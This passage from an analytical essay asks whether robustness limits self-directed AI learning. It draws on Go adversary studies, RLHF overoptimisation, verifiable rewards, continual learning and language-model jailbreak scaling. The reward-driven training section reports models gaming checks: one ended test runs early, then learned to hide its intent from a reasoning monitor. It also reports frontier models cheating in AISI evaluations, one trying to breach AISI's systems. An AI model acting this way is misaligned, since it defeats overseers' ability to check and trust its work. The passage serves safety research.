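The defences did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo in 97% of games. The newly trained adversary, which won 81% of games against the defended program at 512 visits, won only 4% at 4,096. But the repeated rounds of attack and defence took a lot of compute, because finding the attacks used 18 times as much as training against them. The defended program also became weaker at ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the undefended version it started from when both used equal search. This resembles the loss of accuracy in image classifiers trained to be robust, although the rules of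 Go don't require a trade-off between playing well and resisting tricks.

Tseng and colleagues also proposed a human standard for robustness. A program fails if, at some moments, a person of ordinary skill who took over without hindsight would consistently and deliberately do much better. Every program they tested failed, because an amateur could defend against these attacks almost every time.

Later work has not settled whether the gap is closed. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and cut the original adversary's success from 70% to 24%, but KataGo's own training had already overcome that static attack. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to fix particular blind spots continued through 2025. KataGo switched its self-play to transformers in August 2026, and its strongest network is now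 a transformer. Since the ring trick also worked on the earlier transformer, there is little reason to expect the switch alone to fix the weakness. Nobody seems to have published a test of the 2026 networks against a freshly trained adversary.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

A program that plays itself learns about the positions its own style of play produces. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the defence study, Wu explains that rings are rare in self-play and that what KataGo learns from ordinary fights between groups does not carry over to them well enough. There are also many kinds of ring, which differ in size, enclosed space and whether the group inside can survive, and an adversary needs to find only one kind that KataGo misjudges.

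If one kind of ring fight arose once in 100,000 games, KataGo's 57 million training games would include about 570 examples. Misplaying all of them would barely affect the network's average performance, so training would provide only a weak signal for correcting the mistake.

The invented example below shows how one program can have a better average win rate than another but a far worse worst case. The percentages are the share of games each program wins.

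| Opponent | Share of games | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 50% | 99% | 90% |
| Amateurs | 49.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Trickster | 0.1% | 3% | 95% |
| **Average** | | **99.4%** | **95.0%** |
| **Worst case** | | **3%** | **90%** |

Training that rewards the average result will produce Program A. If the other games were split evenly between professionals and amateurs, the trickster would have to play nearly 5% of all games for Program B to have the better average. In self-play, an opponent like the trickster hardly ever appears.

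Game theorists measure the worst case by *exploitability*, which is how much more the best possible opponent gains than it would against perfect play. If colours are assigned at random, no opponent can expect to win more than half its games against perfect play. The adversary won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points. Even a high average win rate against ordinary opponents would not have revealed this weakness.

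More search helps only slowly, probably because the exploration bonus in the search formula grows slowly for moves with a low policy probability. If the policy gives the one saving move a probability of 0.0001, its bonus is about 0.001 after 100 visits (again taking α as 1), and the search will probably ignore it. After ten million visits the bonus is about 0.3, which may be enough, but the network still has to rate the move as good. Wu found that both the policy and the value were wrong in the two-stone trick. The network's predictions stayed the same when Wu changed the rule about repeated positions, even though that rule, which almost never matters elsewhere, decides the outcome there.

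In theory, an idealised form of self-play reaches a strategy that nobody can exploit. Practical self-play falls short of this to different degrees in different games. *GARIP* (2026) tested this on small games by training new opponents against frozen self-play agents. In a game where the learner did not cycle through strategies that beat one another, plain self-play was the hardest method to exploit, and the new opponent won only 25% of the time. In games with such cycles, pulling the learner towards a running average of its earlier strategies helped. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found self-play agents brittle in poker and other games under a different threat model, where the attacker can remove some of the agent's legal moves.

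Other training methods aim more directly at worst-case performance, either by training against a population of different opponents or by trying to approximate an unexploitable strategy. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying both in Go. Their results count against the usual kind of self-play, but a different kind of self-directed learning might still produce a robust Go program.

### What the Go case does to the claim

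KataGo refutes the strong form of the bottleneck version. It taught itself to play better than any human while a player of beginner's strength could still beat it. The common-difficulty version also fails as a general rule, because Go programs became superhuman without becoming robust. KataGo appeared in 2019, and its May 2024 network was still easy to exploit after more than a year of adversarial training. A forecaster waiting for Go programs to become robust would have had no warning that they were about to become superhuman.

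The evidence supports the by-product version somewhat better. Wang and colleagues tried crude attacks, such as playing random moves around the edge of the board. Playing without search, a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to that attack, while the 2022 version lost fewer than half. KataGo's greater ability gave it some protection against crude attacks, but very little against an adversary trained to beat it.

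Defenders of the claim can reply that Go is a poor test of it. The rules never change, a computer can score any finished game exactly, and a program that plays itself largely decides which positions it will meet, so it can become superhuman without learning about rings. A system that learns in the open world has no such control, and it may not get far until it can work out the right rule from a few unfamiliar cases. That ability would also let a Go program see through the ring trick after a loss or two, as people do. If so, KataGo shows how far a system can get without that ability in a small world with exact scoring, and robustness could still arrive together with broader self-directed learning.

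The Go studies don't rule this out. But most surprises in the open world do not come from someone searching for the learner's weakest point. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them exploited these flaws before the researchers trained an adversary. KataGo could handle whatever strong players happened to try and still lose to a beginner's trick. An open-world learner might likewise handle ordinary novelty well and deliberate attacks badly. The reply is more convincing for a system that faces determined attackers throughout training, since it would have to resist them in order to learn.

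KataGo was also frozen while the adversary learned. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that updates the program as attackers look for exploits, and a system that kept learning might fix each weakness soon after first losing to it. Wu's training was a slow version of the same idea, with people choosing many of the positions to study. It stopped each known attack, but new adversaries kept finding others.

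Even in Go, exact scoring did not protect every part of the learning process. The value half of KataGo's network learns to estimate who will win from a given position, and the ring trick works because it rates lost positions as nearly certain wins. The results of finished games correct these estimates only in the kinds of position that self-play reaches.

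## Reward-driven training: when the learner exploits its own feedback

Developers often train a second model to grade summaries, advice or research plans, because their quality can't be counted the way KataGo's training could count the board at the end of every game. In the bottleneck version of the claim, the learner then acts as an attacker on the grader, even if nobody intends it, because training pushes the learner towards whatever the grader overrates.

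The best argument that robustness should matter for self-directed learning is that a learner can exploit flaws in its grader. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates several training methods by how likely this is. The risk is high when the learner trains against a learned grader, even if AI assistants help people with the grading. It is low to medium when the learner only imitates human examples, but imitation is limited to about human performance. The methods that could take a system past its teachers therefore most need a robust grader. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) expects future AI systems to keep training a "student" model against a "teacher" model in this way.

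### Finding where true quality starts to fall

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To see where this goes wrong, researchers need people to judge the resulting answers, and collecting enough judgements is expensive.

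Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the labels to train "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

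They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. One of their questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a small proxy selected "A sponge". With a hundred, it selected an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. With 30,000, it selected a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, but the averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

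The curves depend on how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from where they started. The measure is the *KL divergence*: for each answer the new model gives, take the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, and average the results. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score rises and falls as

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

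reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well.

Suppose α is 0.8, β is 0.2, and the proxy score rises by 1 for each unit of d. These values are invented, but the curve has the shape Gao and colleagues found. Scores are in standard deviations of the gold score.

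| Answers per question (n) | KL divergence | d | Proxy score | True (gold) score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The slope of the true score, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/2β = 2, or about 150 answers per question. Searching beyond that point makes the chosen answer worse while the proxy score keeps rising, so someone who saw only the proxy score would not notice the decline.

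Two kinds of error separate the scores. The first is random noise in the proxy's ratings, which means the top-rated answer is chosen partly by luck. Ordinary noise slows improvement but can't reverse it. The reversal comes mostly from the second kind, which occurs on answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping. In the row for 60,000 answers, the gap between the scores is 2.63, of which noise accounts for 0.63 and unfamiliar answers for 2.00.

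Larger proxies had a smaller β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a smooth improvement in robustness. Halving β in the example moves the peak from a KL divergence of 4 to 16 and doubles the best true score to 1.6. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the proxy's size. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a modest fall in β moves it a long way. With α at 0.6, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7 to 55.

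I would expect a bigger learner to be a better attacker, but that isn't what happened.

Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. They warn that a much more capable learner might manipulate its grader deliberately, which could stop their scaling laws from holding.

The experiment supports the bottleneck mechanism, since the grader's quality determined how far training could usefully go. It gives less support to using robustness as a separate early-warning measure. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal error on ordinary test comparisons would be equally robust under optimisation, whatever their size and training data, and they found weak evidence for this. If that is right, forecasters can measure a grader's accuracy on ordinary comparisons and would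 not need to measure its robustness separately.

However, large reward models are still vulnerable to attack. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) exposed failures in a reward model with 340 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest proxy in the 2022 experiment. Retraining on such failures reduced reward hacking.

### Can fresh human labels make up for a fragile grader?

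In the online discussion of Adam Gleave's FAR.AI essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed that RLHF needs robust reward models. He argued that when the learner finds an exploit, people see the resulting outputs and rate them poorly, and the reward model learns from the correction. The reward model therefore only has to be right about the kind of output the learner currently produces. In Greenblatt's view, poor robustness amounts to poor *sample efficiency*, meaning that training needs more human labels than it otherwise would. He expected larger models to need fewer labels and companies to have a strong incentive to reduce the number further. His argument assumes that the learner can't fool the people who rate its outputs.

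Gleave agreed up to a point, but thought the extra labels could be very expensive. If people have to correct most exploits one by one, the number of labels needed might grow exponentially, whereas it would grow only linearly with a grader that generalised well. Deliberate adversarial training makes models more robust but still leaves them vulnerable, and Gleave saw no reason why the accidental version in RLHF should do better. Gleave worried most about teaching a model to outperform people, because that could take far more training than bringing out an ability the model already has, and fresh labels might not arrive fast enough.

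In a later exchange, Gleave mostly accepted Greenblatt's description of ordinary RLHF. At worst, the learner would jump from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. They still disagreed, mainly about work too complex for people to judge, where reliable human correction may not be available.

Gao and colleagues had already worked out what fresh labels might be worth. If developers split training into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the final score under reinforcement learning becomes

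R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 0.6, β = 0.3 and d = 7.4, the true score returns to zero after a single stage but reaches about 3.1 over four stages. This favours Greenblatt's position, because a fragile grader limits each stage but not the whole of training. But the formula assumes that every new reward model is as good as the last. Gleave doubts this for tasks beyond human ability, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

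Without fresh labels, the returns are poor. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true improvement that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The reason is that training resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million only about 4.9. Ignoring constants, doubling the limit set by 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion.

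Aouad and colleagues then tested the predicted dependence on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 99% of the variation in the peak true score for their smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. The researchers collected all the labels before optimisation began, so the experiment doesn't test Greenblatt's remedy.

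Greenblatt also pointed to direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model, and so seemed to leave the learner with nothing to attack. Gleave suspected that the problem would merely become implicit, and suggested testing this with the 2022 experiment's method. Rafailov and colleagues ran much the same test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Gleave's suspicion looks correct, although the study measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the answers, and GPT-4 is a fallible grader too.

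Greenblatt has the stronger argument wherever people can judge the outputs. Companies can then tolerate fragile graders, and progress doesn't depend on robust ones.

### Rewards that a program can check

Developers can also score a model's output without a learned grader. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known correct one. For a coding task, it runs the model's code on *unit tests*, which are sample inputs with known correct outputs. For a formal proof, a proof checker verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic.

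In a typical training step, the model makes 16 attempts at one problem. If the program accepts four, training makes the reasoning in those four more likely and the reasoning in the other twelve less likely. The model generates all the reasoning itself, so this is a form of self-directed learning, though people still supply the problems and the checks.

DeepSeek trained R1 largely this way, partly to avoid reward hacking. The company said, when describing the earlier experimental model R1-Zero, that learned reward models might be open to reward hacking in large-scale training. R1's high scores in competition mathematics therefore didn't depend on a robust learned grader. The bottleneck argument may be correct about learned graders, but it failed to predict progress in mathematics and coding mainly because developers found a way to train models for those tasks without them.

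The checks differ in how much faulty work they let through. A proof checker lets through very little, unless it has a bug or the formal statement is not the theorem people had in mind. Comparing final answers lets through faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Unit tests are weaker still, because they cover only a few inputs. For example, the tests for a program that identifies leap years might cover only 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by four would pass all three tests but get 1900 wrong. A program that only stores the three expected answers would also pass.

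If such a program is the only one of 16 attempts to pass, training will reinforce whatever produced it. The learner is then attacking the tests, as it would attack a reward model.

### Models still game the checks

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a case of this in 2025. During training on coding tasks, a model learned to end the program before all the tests had run, and to trigger an error that made the testing software skip them. The researchers noticed by using another model to monitor the learner's written reasoning, where the plan was often explicit. When they also used that monitor, itself a learned grader, to penalise the learner, it eventually learned to evade the monitor by cheating without writing down its intention.

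More recent evidence comes from *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations and analysed the cybersecurity ones in detail. In these, a model must hack into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. A program can check the flag exactly, but a correct flag doesn't show how the model got it. AISI counted a model as cheating when it broke the rules or went outside the task's scope, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that ran the test.

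All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives these rates, over 475 runs for each model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |

The differences between the three GPT models are small enough to be due to chance. The true rates may be higher, because AISI relied on an automated monitor that can miss cases. A configuration error had made one evaluation impossible to solve, and during it a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

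These figures count attempts, and AISI also reviews transcripts by hand. As far as AISI knows, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. The evaluations show that someone or something must judge how the model reached a result, even when the result itself can be checked exactly. Because they took place after training, they don't show how often cheating earned a reward during training.

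AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and suggests that the details of training matter more. This is some evidence against the by-product version of the claim, at least for this kind of robustness, because greater ability didn't make models stick to the intended task. There is also some evidence against the bottleneck version, because models became very good at coding and hacking while the checks on their work still had loopholes. Presumably they could still improve because most rewards went to real solutions and developers could repair the loopholes they noticed.

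### Where the bottleneck may still hold

The bottleneck argument is most plausible where no program can check success and people can't judge it reliably or quickly. For example, it may take years to learn whether a research direction was promising. DeepSeek's experience with R1 is weak evidence that learned graders limit training on work that is harder to check. DeepSeek used these graders for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

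An experiment could test this directly. Researchers would choose tasks whose results experts can eventually verify at great expense, and build several graders that are equally accurate on ordinary outputs but differ in how well they resist adaptive attack. They would then train copies of one model against each grader, with the same number of fresh human labels, and have experts score the results. If true quality peaked later and higher with the more robust graders, robustness would be limiting the learning, and measuring it would give forecasters information that ordinary accuracy does not. If the peaks coincided, measuring accuracy would be enough.

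The argument also implies that self-directed learning on hard-to-check tasks should stall until graders become harder to fool and then speed up, while progress on checkable tasks continues regardless. A large jump on hard-to-check tasks while graders were still as easy to fool would be strong evidence against the argument. Such a jump could happen if skills that models learn from mathematics and coding carry over to research judgement, because developers could then improve models on hard-to-check tasks without better graders.

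## Continual learning: when new training damages old knowledge

Unlike a Go program, a system that works in the open world can't do all its learning in advance. It would need *continual learning*, which *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) defines as learning incrementally from a stream of data that changes over time.

Neural networks are bad at continual learning. If a network learns to recognise ten kinds of animal and then trains only on ten kinds of vehicle, it gets better at recognising vehicles but quickly forgets how to recognise the animals. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem in small networks more than 35 years ago, and called it catastrophic because people forget much less. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 news article in Transformer, reports that large language models still have the problem and that bigger ones may have it worse.

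A network stores everything it knows in the same weights, so training an animal classifier on vehicles changes the weights it uses to recognise animals, and training on vehicles doesn't penalise the damage. This explains why the network forgets something, but not why it forgets so much, because small random changes to the millions of weights in a large network barely affect what it does. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a new task changes the weights in the directions that most harm performance on the old task, much as an attacker would.

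### Forgetting as an accidental attack

Carlini notes in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that an attack uses the same procedure as training, except that training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attack changes the input to raise it. In continual learning, training on a new task lowers the loss on that task but raises the loss on the old task as a side effect.

Once a network has learned the old task well, its weights sit near the bottom of a valley in the old task's loss. The ground there is level, so the damage from a small change Δ to the weights depends on how sharply the valley curves:

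rise in old-task loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

H, called the Hessian, is a matrix that records the curvature in every direction. Suppose a network has two weights, and the curvature is 100 along the first and 1 along the second. If training changes them by x and y, the loss rises by ½(100x² + y²). Three changes of the same length, 0.1, have very different effects:

| Direction of the change | Rise in old-task loss |
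|---|---|
| Along the flat direction | 0.005 |
| Random (average) | 0.25 |
| Along the sharp direction | 0.5 |

The aligned step raises the loss only twice as much as a random one because, with two weights, a random step is quite likely to point roughly in the harmful direction. With many weights, it almost never does. Suppose a model has 10,000 weights, with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in all the others. A random step of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.0001, while an aligned step of the same length raises it by 0.5, 5,000 times as much.

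Peng and colleagues write the same formula as

rise ≈ ½ · α · (length of Δ)² · (average curvature)

where α is the damage relative to a random step of the same length. It is about 2 for the aligned step in the small example and 5,000 in the large one. The alignment doesn't have to be perfect, either. If only a tenth of the step's squared length lies in the sharp direction, α is still about 500.

### What the experiments found

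Peng and colleagues trained three types of image network on some of the classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and then on other classes, with no protection against forgetting. Nearly 10% of the weight change, measured by squared length, fell in the sharpest 0.06% of directions, roughly 170 times the share expected from a random change. α was around 1,000. Random changes of the same size caused negligible forgetting.

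To test whether tasks share sharp directions only because their data look alike, the researchers trained networks on images and then on judging the sentiment of sentences. The alignment still appeared, so they concluded that the weights learned on the old task must carry the information. After training, each layer passes on a few patterns strongly and the rest weakly. The same layers shape both the old task's curvature and the new task's updates, which pushes both into the same small set of directions.

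They proved this for deep *linear* networks, whose layers only multiply and add. With L layers, d inputs and roughly r independent patterns that matter for the old task, the bound simplifies to

α ≳ L·d / 2r

For images of handwritten digits, d is 784 and r is at most 10, so α is at least about 78 in a two-layer network. In a single-layer network, d takes the place of r and the bound is only 0.5, below the value of 1 for a random step. Experiments showed the same jump in alignment between one layer and two. The proof covers only the first step of new training, on new data made by randomly rotating the old data. Peng and colleagues also measured the alignment in ordinary networks, but how it arises there is still unknown.

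An older family of defences, called gradient projection, removes the part of each update that would change a layer's response to old inputs. These methods cut α from about 1,000 to about 100. Peng and colleagues added a second filter, backGP, which also removes changes to a layer's outputs that the old task is sensitive to. They combined it with a regulariser, an extra training penalty that helps the network keep learning new tasks. These are the results for one gradient projection method on CIFAR-100, divided into 20 tasks:

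| Method | Accuracy just after learning each task | Average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient projection | 88.1% | 18.1 points | 70.0% |
| With the regulariser | 92.5% | 14.9 points | 77.6% |
| With the regulariser and backGP | 90.1% | 0.4 points | 89.8% |

This was backGP's best result in nine comparisons. On average it reduced forgetting by 8.1 points and raised final accuracy by 5.9, but it learned each new task slightly less well. The test was also fairly easy, because each task had its own output layer and the network never had to identify which task a picture belonged to.

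### Would one solution fix both?

Forgetting and adversarial weakness are mathematically similar, but forgetting depends on how sensitive the output is to changes in the weights, and adversarial weakness on how sensitive it is to changes in the input. Reducing one sensitivity needn't reduce the other. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input x by a single weight w, with w = 10 and x = 1. An attacker who adds 0.1 to the input changes the output by 1, whereas training that adds 0.1 to the weight changes the output by only 0.1.

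Deployed chatbots can't forget anything, because their weights are frozen, but users can still jailbreak them. BackGP wouldn't help against a jailbreak, because it restricts changes to the weights and a jailbreak doesn't change them.

Peng and colleagues conjecture a closer parallel, that early training on a new task drifts towards the sharpest directions, much as an attack does when it takes repeated uphill steps. The attack drifts this way because the slope grows fastest in those directions. But training goes downhill, and in a simple valley the slope shrinks fastest in the sharpest directions, so by the same algebra training can drift away from them.

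A single method that both reduced forgetting and improved adversarial robustness would be better evidence of a common cause. The backGP experiments don't provide this evidence, because they measured forgetting and accuracy but not resistance to adversarial inputs. The regulariser is a more promising candidate. It pushes each layer's weight matrix W towards WWᵀ = I, and a layer that satisfies this exactly can't lengthen the signal passing through it. That should limit how much a small change to the input can grow as it passes through the network. The regulariser also reduced forgetting in most of the comparisons. Researchers could train networks with and without it, then measure both forgetting and robust accuracy under an adaptive attack.

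### The argument from an unknown future

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues for a deeper common cause. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people can estimate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Lehman and colleagues think machine learning handles risk well but neglects uncertainty. They imagine an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by their size and thickness. It then finds an unfamiliar species with measurements like those of edible ones. A typical classifier would label the new species edible, but a sensible forager would leave it alone.

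Lehman and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that the world will keep resembling the training data. Optimising hard on that assumption can remove safety margins, much as an airline could save money by carrying only enough fuel for a normal flight. Training on many different tasks doesn't solve the problem, because a researcher still has to choose the tasks. Nor does adversarial training, which covers only the attacks that people or their search programs have found. They call this approach "anticipate-and-train" and contrast it with evolution, which keeps trying many different ways of living and discards those that fail.

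Lehman and colleagues suggest that the same gap may explain why new jailbreaks work on language models and why these models long did badly on ARC, a set of puzzles that test whether a system can learn an unfamiliar skill. Their suggestion is close to the common-difficulty version of the claim.

Lehman and colleagues report no experiments of their own in the paper. They start from the premise that AI systems fail in unfamiliar situations, which has plenty of evidence behind it. They then argue, without testing it, that the field's mathematical assumptions cause these failures and that more data and larger models won't be enough. They acknowledge that the failures of current models keep changing.

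Their main evidence that something better is possible comes from biology. Zebra mussels crossed from Europe to North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast water in the 1980s and thrived in a place their ancestors had never encountered. This shows that evolution can produce organisms that cope with new surroundings, but not which feature of evolution is responsible. The native species that the mussels displaced had also evolved, yet they did not cope with the mussels' arrival. Successful invaders are also a biased sample, because species that died in the ballast tanks get little attention.

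The charge of neglect is somewhat overstated. Dietterich's presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), had already discussed robustness to "unknown unknowns". Even if Lehman and colleagues are right about the gap, KataGo's losses showed that coping with an unfamiliar lake is different from resisting someone searching for your weakest point.

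### How far continual learning has come

At the start of 2026, companies were mostly working around forgetting. According to *Transformer*, developers mix old data into new training, or freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. They also let models use stored notes and very long inputs. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* found no leading model that kept learning by updating its own weights.

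Two Google designs were more ambitious. Titans adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning combines parts that change quickly with parts that change slowly, so that new information need not overwrite the old. Its test model had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Liu sets a much higher standard, which requires a system to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it faces, and absorb the lesson without losing old ones.

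An AI system may be able to learn enough for many purposes by keeping notes. The survey report *Perspectives on continual learning* quotes the writer Dean Ball, who found in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would look through his earlier projects and apply what it learned there to a new one. This kind of learning avoids catastrophic forgetting because the weights never change. It doesn't require robustness either, and it may create a new vulnerability. If an agent copies a malicious instruction from a web page into its notes, the prompt injection could affect many tasks instead of one.

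The same report quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks current models fall short in two abilities needed for learning on the job. These are sample efficiency and "robust self-verification", which means judging their own work reliably even when they optimise against that judgement. The need for self-verification is the bottleneck argument about learned graders, applied to a model that grades itself. But Greenblatt sees both abilities as matters of degree and says that AI is improving at them, so there may be no threshold for a forecaster to watch.

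### More ways in for an attacker

A series of LessWrong posts on continual learning includes a survey of AI safety researchers that received ten responses, one of which could not be published. The posts describe the survey as "fairly low-effort", and not everyone answered every question. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Five of seven respondents put the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years below 50%, but four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI systems would be continual learners.

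Everyone who answered expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities for *adversarial fine-tuning*, in which someone trains a model on examples chosen to corrupt its behaviour. This was one of only three numerical questions, out of 18, on which all the answers fell on the same side of the midpoint. The group was too small to settle the matter, but the mechanism is straightforward. Nothing an attacker sends to a frozen model changes it after the conversation ends, but if a model learns from its users, the attacker's inputs become some of its training data.

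A robustness score would also go out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that safety testers examine a fixed version of a model and assume users will get the same one. A continual learner could resist every known jailbreak on the day of its release and be easy to corrupt a month later. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that better training of a model's character will make it harder to override, even with a lot of further training. If it doesn't, self-directed learning could arrive while robustness is falling, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

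One survey respondent thought that AI companies had held back from continual learning because they can't control what users will write. If so, robustness is a bottleneck for commercial products that learn from the public, and progress in it might give some warning of them. But a company could use a continual learner for its own AI research much earlier, since its employees have little reason to attack it, and outsiders tracking robustness would get no warning of that.

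## Language models: what size and compute do for robustness

In the 2024 talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Adam Gleave asked whether the first AI models able to cause serious large-scale harm will still be vulnerable to simple jailbreaks. Language models have become more capable largely because developers made them bigger and used more compute. If these increases improved robustness as quickly as capability, simple jailbreaks might stop working before models became able to cause such harm.

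*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measures how robustness changes over a more than thousandfold range of model sizes. It uses ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models are weak by current standards, but they were all trained on the same text, so differences between them come mostly from size.

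The researchers turned the models into classifiers for six tasks: judging whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, which of two is more harmless, whether two passwords match, and which of two words is longer. In a seventh task, they tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests.

All three attacks add a short string of text to the end of the prompt. One tries random strings, another uses the model's internal calculations to improve the string, and the third builds the string piece by piece. On the classification tasks, an attack succeeds only if the model classifies the example correctly without the string and incorrectly with it.

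### Bigger models without defensive training

Size improved robustness on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack that uses the model's internals succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the same attack did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on the task of comparing word lengths. Tracking a single task could therefore have suggested that scale was solving the problem or making it worse, depending on the task and the range of model sizes.

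Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were similarly mixed, but the Qwen2.5 chat models were steadily harder to break at larger sizes. Unlike the classifiers, the chat models had been through safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that the larger ones learned more from it.

Tests of newer models as agents also give mixed results. In *INFUSE* (2026), prompt injections compromised OpenAI's GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs but the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in only 8.4%. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a low rate may reflect incompetence, because a weak model sometimes fails before it produces any usable output, harmful or not. In a large public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a model's family and training recipe seemed to matter more for robustness than its capability.

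### What attackers get for more compute

Howe and colleagues found much cleaner trends when they varied the attacker's compute. The success rate rose smoothly along a curve of roughly this form:

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log κ + b

ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the compute the attacker spends, b sets the starting level, and a describes how quickly extra compute pays off. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds of success by 10^a. Here is how an attack that starts with a 1% success rate would improve for two invented values of a:

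| Attack compute | Success if a = 1 | Success if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1% | 1% |
| 10 times as much | 9% | 3% |
| 100 times as much | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 times as much | 91% | 24% |

A tester who stopped at the starting level would give both models the same score. Larger models had a smaller *a* in most combinations of task, model family and attack, with attack compute measured as a share of the compute used for pretraining, the initial and most compute-intensive stage of training. The exceptions included one of the attacks on spam classifiers.

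The smooth curve counts against the expectation that models will become robust at some threshold. Breaking a model takes more and more effort along the curve, but at no point does it become impossible.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

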